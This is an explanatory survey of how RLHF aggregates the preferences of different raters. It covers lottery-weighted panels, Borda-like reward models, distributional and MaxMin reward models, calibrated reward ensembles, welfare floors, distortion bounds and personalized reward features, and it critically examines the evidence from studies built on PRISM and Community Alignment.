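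No choice of group could have pleased most people. The most popular model in the US sample came first in only 45 percent of the opening rounds it appeared in, usually against three other models. A representative group can find the best single compromise, but most people may still have preferred something else.

### Choosing a panel by lottery

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used PRISM to test whether a representative group of raters produces a more representative model. They borrowed sortition from citizens' assemblies, which draw members of the public by lottery to deliberate on a political question. Organizers add quotas because a plain lottery among volunteers would reproduce the volunteers' skew.

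To represent the adult population of the United States, Sana and colleagues set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel could be up to a tenth above or below its share of the population. If 50 percent of adults are married, for example, between 45 and 55 percent of the panel must be. The largest panel they could draw from PRISM's 1,394 usable raters under these quotas had 145 members.

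Many different panels of 145 satisfy the quotas. The LEXIMIN algorithm assigns each panel a probability so that the lowest chance of selection for any rater is as high as possible, then does the same for the next-lowest chance, and so on. Two raters with the same seven characteristics get the same chance. Let πᵢ be rater i's chance of selection. The chances add up to 145, so the average is about 10 percent. People from groups that are scarce in PRISM but common in the United States have higher chances, and people from overrepresented groups have lower ones.

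Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the "hard panel", they drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. For the "soft panel", they kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each by πᵢ. As before, let Nᵢ be the number of comparisons from rater i and Lᵢ the average loss on them. The two objectives are

L_hard = (1/145) Σ Lᵢ, summed over the panel's members

L_soft = (1/145) Σ πᵢ Lᵢ, summed over all raters

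Because Lᵢ is an average, the weight of each comparison includes a factor of 1/Nᵢ. This factor corrects for uneven activity, which pooled training does not do, so every member of the hard panel has the same total weight.

L_soft is the average of L_hard over all the panels that the lottery might draw, because rater i is on the panel with probability πᵢ and otherwise contributes nothing. Training on the soft panel therefore resembles training on every possible panel at once.

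### What the panels achieved

Sana and colleagues used DPO, with β = 0.1, to tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had not been trained as a chat assistant. To compare the resulting models using a statement of what Americans want that did not come from PRISM, they used 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

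The table also includes a model trained on data from the 230 people whom PRISM marks as its representative US sample. The last column shows how many of the other four models, including the untuned Llama, each model beat on average.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Weight of a rater | Win rate against training on everyone | Models beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | Equal | 61.8% | 2.46 |
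| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | By number of comparisons | Not reported | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | By chance of selection | 52.0% | 2.01 |
| Everyone | 1,394 | 57,750 | By number of comparisons | | 1.93 |
| None (untuned model) | | | | | 1.49 |

The order was the same for smaller versions of Llama with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Sana and colleagues report that the panels' advantage grows with model size, and it does in the comparisons they chose. The soft panel's lead over training on everyone, in models beaten, rises from 0.038 to 0.045 to 0.076. The hard panel's lead over the US sample rises from 0.16 to 0.24 to 0.34. But the hard panel's lead over training on everyone, which can also be calculated from their tables, rises from 0.49 to 0.56 and then falls to 0.53. Three sizes are little evidence of a trend, and the largest model is from a slightly different generation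 of Llama than the other two.

### Whether representation explains the result

Moving from training on everyone to the soft panel changes two things at once. Training on everyone pooled the data without the 1/Nᵢ factor, so more active raters had more influence. The soft panel removes that dependence on activity and also weights each rater by demographics. The comparison therefore can't show whether making the panel representative led the model to behave more as Americans want. A model trained on all 1,394 raters with equal weight per person, (1/1,394) Σ Lᵢ, would separate the two effects, but Sana and colleagues did not train one.

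The 1/Nᵢ factor probably did little here, since PRISM's design had already made the raters' contributions similar. In the opening example of the 200 raters, it would reverse the model's behaviour. The factor is the right correction for heavy raters, but PRISM has hardly any, so the modest gain of 2 points is almost no evidence of how well the correction would work on a pool dominated by a few raters.

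The hard panel won 61.8 percent of its contests with the baseline, while the soft panel won 52.0 percent. If representation were the cause, the soft panel should have done about as well as the hard one, because it has the same expected objective and uses ten times as much data. Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN's protection of scarce groups and its equal treatment of similar people could explain why the hard panel also beat PRISM's US sample. But the soft panel's weights come from the same LEXIMIN lottery, so these properties can't explain why the hard panel did better than the soft one.

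Dataset size might instead explain the models' ranking. Every model received 3,538 updates, enough for two passes through the full dataset. The same number of updates repeated each of the hard panel's comparisons about 20 times and each of the US sample's about 12 times. The models rank in order of repetition, with the one trained on the smallest dataset first. Llama started without any training as an assistant, so repeating a small set of good examples more often might improve its answers, whoever supplied the examples.

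Sana and colleagues partly checked for this. The hard panel's model had moved further from its starting point than the model trained on everyone, so they retrained it with 2,200 updates, which made the distances about equal. It still came first, but even then it had been trained on each comparison about 12 times. They don't report results for the control that would settle the question, a model trained on 145 raters drawn at random from PRISM with the same number of updates. If that model did as well as the hard panel's, the quotas would have contributed nothing.

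They also didn't report results for a second panel. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the hard panel's win rate is narrow, from 60.2 to 63.4 percent, but it covers only the variation between questions and between the judge's rankings. It leaves out the variation due to who happened to be drawn for the panel, which could be considerable with 145 people.

The panel's membership also raises doubt about whether fidelity to American values drove the result. The quotas match the United States, but Sana and colleagues filled them from PRISM's whole pool because restricting it to Americans would have left too few people. Only 56 of the 145 members were in PRISM's US group, 27 were in the UK, and the rest were elsewhere. If fidelity to American values were the cause, a panel that was 61 percent foreign should not have beaten PRISM's actual US sample on principles that Americans wrote, but it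 won 57.6 percent of the time.

The judge is a smaller worry. GPT-5.2 usually repeated its ranking when the answers appeared in a different order, which shows that it was consistent but not that Americans would agree with it. It also slightly favoured length, with the longer of two answers winning 53.7 percent of the time. Even if length itself caused those extra wins, it could account for the soft panel's entire 52 percent only if that model's answers were longer than the baseline's in about 77 percent of cases. This seems unlikely for two models trained on the same comparisons. Length can't explain the hard panel's result. A consistent bias toward one model's style could explain it, and only a comparison with human judges would reveal that bias.

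The experiment supports the fairly modest conclusion that changing which raters count, and how much, moved the model in a direction that an AI judge associates with publicly endorsed principles. It doesn't give a good estimate of how much of that shift came from demographic representation.

### What demographic quotas miss

Quotas can only correct for disagreements that follow the chosen characteristics, and many don't. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Forty-nine percent asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it: some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. Participants also split over how human a model should seem and how strict its safeguards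 should be.

At least one of these splits seems to have little to do with demographics. *HumT DumT* (2025) measured how human-like PRISM's preferred and rejected answers sounded, and found that people generally preferred the less human-like ones. This preference did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. A panel could therefore meet every demographic quota and still contain too many people who prefer human-like answers.

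*Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found something similar for safety. In 66.8 percent of comparisons, participants chose an answer edited to reduce risks over the original, and their location, language and experience had no significant overall effect. Some language groups appeared less keen on the edited answers, so a finer analysis might find differences that the overall test missed.

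Quotas on one characteristic at a time also don't control how characteristics combine. A panel can have the right number of women and the right number of graduates even if nearly all its graduates are men. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Reweighting can't help either when none of the offered answers satisfies a preference. Ali and colleagues cite the study behind the Community Alignment dataset, which found much less variation in preferences across 21 models than across people in five countries.

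### What reweighting costs

Weighting raters unequally makes the result depend more on fewer people. If a group makes up 10 percent of PRISM's 1,394 raters but 30 percent of the public, a developer can correct this by multiplying the weight of each of its members by 3 and everyone else's by 0.78. The weighted pool is about as informative as 965 raters with equal weight. On a question that divides people evenly, the typical sampling error rises from 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. For a random panel of 145 people, it would be 4.2 points, though quotas reduce that slightly.

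Whether the correction is worth the added sampling error depends on how much the groups disagree. If support for an answer differs by d points between the group and everyone else, leaving the weights alone biases the result by 0.2 × d. Reweighting all the raters lowers the total error (squared bias plus squared sampling error) once d exceeds about 4.5 points, while relying on a single panel of 145 lowers it only once d exceeds about 20.

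The differences that Ali and colleagues found amount to 5 to 9 points when opinion is evenly divided. Soft weighting would be worthwhile for gaps of that size, but a single small panel would not. The hard panel's large lead over the soft panel is therefore more puzzling, which strengthens the suspicion that something other than representation produced it.

Giving every rater an equal voice can add noise, because one careless click can count as much as a long and consistent record. This hardly matters in PRISM, because most people supplied dozens of comparisons. The noise would be much greater on Arena, where most voters cast only a few votes. A developer could limit it by requiring a minimum number of comparisons, but that would again exclude the least active people.

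Demographic weighting also requires details such as each person's religion and ethnicity, which few preference datasets record and many people would rather not disclose. Adding characteristics such as political views might capture more of what people disagree about, but each new quota makes a panel harder to fill. With seven quotas, PRISM could already supply at most 145 people.

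## Reward models that keep groups of raters apart

A single reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, even when it is trained on data from a representative panel. If half the panel wants blunt criticism and half wants gentle criticism, better quotas can't help, because one score can't express both preferences. A plurality-aware reward model represents differences between raters, or between groups of raters, instead of averaging them.

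### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the problem in general terms as one of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's judgement but never reaches the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. In its example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on ratings from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students miss information they need to afford college.

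When context is hidden, a reward model that gives each answer a single score ranks answers roughly by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower. The proof, like the one for the lottery among raters, starts from the fact that the pooled loss has zero slope at its minimum. At that point, each answer's total predicted wins equal its total wins in the data. If raters compare every pair equally often, an answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores rank answers by their total wins in the data. The result holds only roughly for real datasets, because raters see some pairs more often than others and the reward model shares features across answers.

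An example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how the ranking can go wrong. Raters judge three answers, and each rater always picks the one with the higher utility.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 60% | 65% | 25% |

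A has more than twice B's average utility, and 60 percent of raters prefer it to either alternative. But B has a higher win rate than A because hardly any raters prefer C to B. A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores B about 0.15 above A. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives each answer equally often, the trained model would give B 81 percent of the time. Deleting C from the dataset would put A above B, since more raters prefer A to B than the reverse.

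The percentages in the first three rows are shares of comparisons, so if the people who love A rated less often than everyone else, A would fall further behind.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, it gives each answer a mean m and a spread s, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

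P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

Comparisons can reveal a spread even though nobody reports one. Suppose a bold answer has mean 2 and spread 2, a bland answer has mean 1 and spread 0.5, and a poor answer has mean −1 and spread 0.5. The bold answer beats the bland one 69 percent of the time but loses to the poor one 7 percent of the time, while the bland answer almost never loses to the poor one. A model that gives each answer a single score can't reproduce this pattern, because an answer with a higher score must do better against every opponent. The reward model can fit these results only by giving the bold answer a wide spread.

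A cautious developer can then choose answers by a low percentile of the range instead of the mean. The 1st percentile is −2.7 for the bold answer and −0.2 for the bland one, so the developer would choose the bland answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's 2022 dataset using Llama 2, a 2023 model. The hidden context was whether a rater had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. They checked the resulting reward models on 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. One answer in each pair was safe, and the other complied with the prompt.

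| Training data | Score used | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and spread: mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean and spread: 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Ten score levels: mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
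| Both | Ten score levels: 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from a version that assigns a probability to each of ten possible scores. Its cautious rule roughly halved the preference for harmful answers compared with using a single score. The gain from the mean-and-spread version is less certain because each rate has a typical sampling error of about 3 percentage points.

The hidden context in this test was partly artificial. In the original dataset, the prompt usually revealed whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harm, so the researchers had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard. The test also separates two tasks rather than two groups of people.

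The method is perhaps more useful as a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of variation in scores that came from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context. With the mean-and-spread version, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. A developer can infer from a low share that something is missing, but not whether the cause is the raters' values, their instructions or answers that are hard to judge.

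The cautious rule also doesn't settle a dispute in which every answer upsets somebody. Blunt and gentle criticism, for example, would both have a wide spread of scores, and their low percentiles might be about equal. The spread also depends on each view's share of the comparisons, so a view common among people who rarely rate would hardly widen it.

### MaxMin-RLHF and the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts raters into groups based on their choices. The method needs a record of who made each comparison, but raters don't have to say which group they belong to. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each rater to the group whose reward model makes that person's choices most probable, retrains each reward model on its own group's comparisons, and repeats both steps until the groups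 stop changing.

The language model comes next. At each round of reinforcement learning, the algorithm calculates the average reward that the current model earns from each group's reward model. It then updates the language model to please the group with the lowest average. The objective is

maximize min_g E[r_g(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r_g is the reward model of group g and the minimum runs over all groups.

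In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80 percent of the preference data favoured film reviews with a positive tone and 20 percent favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. However, these two preferences are easy to satisfy together.

A larger experiment used Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences. The researchers varied the ratio of one group to the other and trained a single reward model at each ratio. The table gives their results for one of three pairs of groups. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred the tuned model to the original Tulu 2.

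| Training | Reward model accuracy, large group | Reward model accuracy, small group | Win rate, large group | Win rate, small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward model, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward model, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward model, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
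| MaxMin-RLHF | | | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Even when a group made up a third of the raters, the reward model predicted its preferences no better than chance. When the group was outnumbered 10 to 1, the reward model more than half the time picked the answer that group liked less.

The evidence for the remedy is weaker. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their algorithm correctly sorted 60 simulated raters, 30 from each group, after four rounds. They give one MaxMin result for each pair of groups, not one for each ratio, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would find and serve a group outnumbered 10 to 1. Compared with the single reward model trained on equal groups, which is the fairest comparison, MaxMin-RLHF raised win rates by 2 to 8 percentage points for one group and 1 to 2 for the other across the three pairs. The test had only 50 prompts, so the typical sampling error of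 a win rate is about 7 points.

### What a small group can do

Under MaxMin-RLHF, a group's size doesn't affect its influence because the objective doesn't include it. Suppose the method sorts the 200 raters of the opening example into the 68 who prefer the blunt answer and the 132 who prefer the gentle one, and each group's reward model scores the group's preferred answer 1 and the other 0. A language model that gives the blunt answer with probability q gets an average score of q from the first group's reward model and 1 − q from the second's. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the lower of the two scores, which is highest when q = ½, so the language model gives each answer half the time. It would do the same if the groups had 2 and 198 members, or if one of them had made nearly all the comparisons.

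Treating groups equally gives each member of a tiny group much more weight than a member of a large one. With only two groups, the algorithm would probably merge a handful of unusual raters into a larger group, but with twenty, the same handful might get its own reward model and influence every update. Equal treatment also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

Heavy raters keep their advantage inside each group, because the method pools the comparisons of everyone in the group. The blunt group's 14 heavy raters would supply 56,000 of its 62,000 comparisons, or 90 percent. On every question other than bluntness, such as how long an answer should be, the group's reward model would mostly reflect those 14 people.

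The objective also compares scores from different reward models, although only the gaps between scores within each model are meaningful. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores could prevent that group from ever counting as the worst off, so the developer has to fix a zero point for each group. If each group's less-liked answer scores 0, and the favourites score 1 in one group and 3 in the other, the rule gives the first group its favourite 75 percent of the time. But that group's score gap may be small only because its raters were careless and chose erratically.

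Measuring each group's gain over the starting model doesn't solve this. If everyone in a group clicks at random, its reward model should score every response the same, so the group's gain is always zero. The lowest gain across groups then can't exceed zero, and training can do no better than leave the starting model unchanged. In practice, the reward model would fit some random pattern in that group's clicks, and training would optimize for that pattern instead.

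*MPO* (2025) says that MaxMin-RLHF has notable practical limitations and instead proposes a post-processing method for mixing diverse preferences.

### Reward models that vote like the raters

Sorting people into groups assumes that those who agree on one topic will agree on others, which is often false. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses neither groups nor rater identities. Its method trains a small set of reward models and treats each one as a voter. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for every two answers to a prompt, the share of reward models that score one higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. For example, if 62 percent of raters prefer the blunter of two answers, about five out of eight equally weighted reward models should score it higher.

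The developer then tunes a separate language model with each reward model. The developer can show users answers from several of these language models, let each user pick one, or draw a model at random for each request. In the same example, a random draw would still produce the gentle answer about 38 percent of the time, while RLHF with a single reward model would cut that to less than 1 percent.

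The number of reward models doesn't have to grow with the number of raters. Suppose a developer could draw k raters at random and copy each one's preferences exactly into a reward model. If a share p of the population prefers an answer, the share of models that prefer it has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 reward models therefore has a typical error of at most 10 percentage points for a population of any size. Finding a good set is harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated one, even for a single prompt, assuming that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science.

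As a shortcut, they instead fit one reward model to the recorded shares, fit the next to the remaining error, and readjust all the weights after each addition. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, sets of two to four reward models were better calibrated than any single reward model that always sides with one answer. The gains levelled off at around six models.

A reward model that always sides with the majority is an easy benchmark to beat, since on a 62 to 38 split it misses the true share by 38 points. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 62 percent exactly if one reads its score gap as a probability. The case for a set of reward models rests on the next step, when RLHF turns a single score into near-certainty. Instead of training the language models, Halpern and colleagues had every reward model rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings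 differed.

Calibration alone doesn't correct for heavy raters. Its definition gives every rater the same chance of being drawn, but in a dataset, raters who make more judgements count for more. In the example of the 200 raters, five of eight reward models would score the blunt answer higher, although only 34 percent of raters prefer it. If each rater had equal weight, about three of the eight would score it higher, but this correction requires knowing who made each judgement, and the method was designed to work without that information.

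The method also needs several raters for each comparison, so it can't be used on PRISM. Even with perfect data, the reward models may not resemble real people. If half of raters like blunt criticism and half like short answers, you can't tell from the shares whether these are the same people. One of the reward models could therefore have a combination of tastes that no rater in the pool has.

A calibrated set could include a reward model with views that most people find repugnant. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove extreme members with a limited loss of calibration. But their definition of "extreme" depends on how often even the best possible reward model disagrees with raters. On MultiPref, an average of 63 percent of raters side with the majority, so even the best model disagrees with raters at least 37 percent of the time. Three times that rate is more than 100 percent,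 so no reward model could be three times as bad. The theorem therefore offers little protection against such models where opinion is most divided.

### A floor on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a compromise between serving the average and the worst off. Their rule maximizes average welfare while keeping everyone's welfare at or above a set floor. A rater's welfare is again the gain over coin-flipping, so a negative figure means the model serves that rater worse than a coin flip would.

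In a small example of the trade-off, ten raters care about two topics. On the first, nine get 1 more unit of utility from answer A than from answer B, and the tenth gets 3 units less. On the second, all ten get 1 more unit from the same answer.

| | Average welfare maximized | No welfare below zero |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model gives A on the disputed topic | 100% | 67% |
| Welfare of each of the nine | 1 | 0.67 |
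| Welfare of the tenth | −1 | 0 |
| Average welfare | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The floor raises the weight of anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Here, maximizing average welfare with triple weight for the tenth rater would make A and B score equally on the disputed topic, which allows the compromise. If the disputed topic were the only one, a floor of zero would force the model to choose A or B with equal probability. A developer can set a looser floor, such as one that lets each rater lose up to a tenth of the most they could have gained. Raising the floor as far as possible turns the rule into a version of MaxMin for individuals.

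Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the rule to 2,387 raters from Community Alignment, a dataset with over 200,000 comparisons. They described answers by 15 features, estimated each rater's tastes, and calculated how every rater would fare under different rules. Pooled training, maximizing average welfare, and an equal lottery among raters each harmed some raters. A floor kept everyone above the chosen level, but mean welfare fell as the floor approached zero.

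Most of that loss came from a few raters whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. If one of them left the pool, the model could move back toward what the others wanted, and they would all gain. The floor protects such a rater equally whether they supplied 20 comparisons or 2,000, so it limits what heavy raters can impose on others.

It also makes the result sensitive to errors about individuals. The researchers estimated 15 numbers for each rater, and some raters supplied barely 20 comparisons. The fitted tastes predicted 74.5 percent of choices on comparisons held back from the estimation. The researchers also used two random halves of the data to estimate how each rater's presence affects every other rater, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. Some of the people who appear to need protection may therefore just be hard to measure. The researchers also calculated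 these results from fitted tastes and didn't train a language model with a floor.

### How far pooled training can fall short of the best average

Pooled training doesn't achieve the best average utility either, which matters when judging how much a floor lowers the average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large pooled training's shortfall can be. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any permitted model could provide to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that average utility could be as low as half of what was possible.

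In their setting, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers the first of two answers with probability σ(c × gap), where the gap is the first answer's utility minus the second's. The number c measures how decisive people are. It is about 4.6 if they choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99 percent of the time. When each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

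D = c / (4σ(c) − 2)

however many people take part. For c = 4.6, D is about 2.34.

The loss arises because choices reflect strong preferences only weakly, as in the earlier example of four raters. In a case close to the limit, 18 percent of people get 1 unit of utility from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 82 percent get 0.1 units from B and nothing from A. A narrowly loses, with 49.6 percent of comparisons, although its average utility is 2.2 times that of B.

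RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the distortion of RLHF is at most D², or about 5.5 for c = 4.6. With the usual penalty, it can grow exponentially with c. As in the three-answer example, an answer's score depends partly on which answers it was compared with. Suppose raters compared A and B almost entirely with a third answer, C, and the penalty then keeps the model from giving C. The model must choose between A and B using scores that are a poor guide to how the two compare with each other. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can do this badly when the compared answers come from the starting model.

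An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum of 2.34, with or without the penalty. Instead of using scores, it searches for a model that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other permitted model. Such a model at least ties with the one that has the best average utility, which limits how much lower its own average utility can be.

These are worst cases, and the losses may be smaller with real preferences. In the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined, an equal lottery among raters lost only a limited fraction of the best average welfare. Pooled training resembles such a lottery when raters are equally active and decisive. But Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone makes the same number of comparisons, so any distortion from heavy raters is additional. Average welfare can also be high while a minority is badly served.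 *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends this work to guarantees for groups.

When people make more than one comparison, the lower bound applies only to methods that seldom choose an answer that loses to every other answer. A method that tracks which comparisons came from the same person might do better, because it could recognize a minority with strong preferences. Someone who chooses A over B nine times out of ten probably cares more about the difference than someone who does so six times out of ten, but a developer can see this only by keeping each person's choices together.

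## Reward models that learn each rater separately

To fit a separate reward model to each rater, a developer needs a dataset that records who made each choice and has enough comparisons from each person to reveal a pattern. The answers being compared must also differ in ways that people care about. Meta built Community Alignment, a public dataset, with these needs in mind.

### Answers too alike to reveal a preference

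*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset and the problem that led to it. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers only secular answers, a religious rater's choice between them can't show a preference for a faith-based one.

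To see how much people's preferences vary, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers: an ordinary one from Meta's Llama 3.3 and three that the researchers had picked for expressing different values. Most sets of answers varied along one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

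Preferences on these scales varied widely within each country but little between countries. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers were nearly all secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41 percent of people's scores fell in the range the models covered. The true gap may be smaller, because the scores leave out every case where someone chose Llama's ordinary answer.

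Developers usually sample a model several times to get answers for raters to compare, but the answers all reflect the same habits. On average across the models, only 15 percent of sets of four answers included a traditional one, and 30 percent included one that expressed survival values. Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. With this method, 60 percent of sets included a traditional answer and 53 percent included one that expressed survival values.

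They also tested whether a model could learn these values through tuning. GPT-4o played a rater who always favours one value and chose between answers to PRISM's prompts. They then tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on those choices with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the tuned model expressed the value more than the original did. A result near 50 percent means that tuning had little effect.

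| Value favoured | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, asked for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Asking one model for variety worked much better than collecting answers from 21 models. But the test suits the new method, because the prompt asks for diverse values and the researchers measured values. They acknowledge their evidence is weaker for other kinds of preference.

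Forcing variety among candidate answers can also mislead a reward model. Movva and colleagues found that emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points in Community Alignment, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on this data could learn to penalize the subject even when it is relevant.

### Who rated Community Alignment

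Meta recruited 3,603 raters through a data-labelling company: 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. They made 233,319 choices, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Each choice of one answer from four is recorded as a single comparison, although the choice implies three comparisons between pairs. The raters' instructions were to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value.

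The median rater held 26 conversations and made 67 choices, compared with 6 conversations and 19 choices in PRISM. The busiest rater held 249 conversations, and each conversation had at most four choices, so no rater supplied more than about 0.4 percent of the data. Even with the most uneven split these figures allow, the effective number of raters would be above 400.

At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement directly, which they can't do with PRISM. But a sample of ten gives only a rough estimate of how a population is divided, with a typical sampling error of up to 16 percentage points.

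Learning each rater separately doesn't help represent people who are missing from the pool, and the pool is less representative than the survey. Men made up 69 percent of the Indian raters, and people over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. Everyone needed some English to read the instructions. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education. Nearly three-quarters of its Indian members had completed post-secondary education.

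### Shared features and personal weights

Sixty-seven choices are far too few to train a separate network with billions of parameters. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, therefore divide the reward model into a large part that all raters share and a small part for each person. The shared network turns a prompt x and an answer y into a short list of numbers φ(x, y), called reward features. Each rater i has a list of weights wᵢ of the same length. The rater's score for an answer is the inner product of the two lists:

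rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · φ(x, y)

P(rater i prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(wᵢ · (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)))

Suppose there are two features, directness and warmth. Anna's weights are 1 and 0.5, and Ben's are 0.5 and 1.

| Answer | Directness | Warmth | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gentle criticism | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Vague reply | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Anna would choose the blunt answer over the gentle one 73 percent of the time, and Ben would choose it 27 percent of the time. Both rank the vague answer last. If they compared the blunt and gentle answers equally often, a single reward model would learn to give those two answers the same score, even though Anna usually prefers the blunt one and Ben usually prefers the gentle one.

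The formula also shows why raters need to see varied answers. If two answers are equally warm, warmth drops out of the difference, so a rater's choice between them doesn't help estimate how much that rater values warmth.

Training adjusts the shared network and the raters' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Nobody has to name the features or explain a choice. For a new rater, the developer freezes the network and estimates only that rater's weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression, which a computer can solve quickly and reliably.

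Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) independently proposed nearly the same design in *LoRe*. In their version, a rater's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so each person's reward function is a mixture of shared ones.

### How many comparisons a new rater needs

Barreto and colleagues tested their method on simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The reward model was not given these properties and had to learn its own features. They trained a version with 32 features on 60 simulated raters and tested it on 500 others. A single reward model for everyone predicted 62.6 percent of the new raters' choices.

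| Comparisons from each new person | Accuracy with personal weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five comparisons or fewer, personal weights did worse than the single reward model. Most of the possible gain came with the first 30 comparisons, although the figure for 30 is uncertain by about 8 points. The simulated raters never made mistakes, so real raters with equally varied tastes would probably need more comparisons.

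The shared features mattered as much as each rater's weights. When the researchers fitted personal weights to the features of an ordinary reward model, using ten comparisons per person, accuracy was only 62.9 percent. Features learned without distinguishing between raters apparently did not capture most of the raters' disagreements.

Bose and colleagues tested their version on real people's choices from PRISM and a dataset of Reddit post summaries. The results below are for raters who were not in the training data.

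| Dataset | Examples from each new rater | Single reward model | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |

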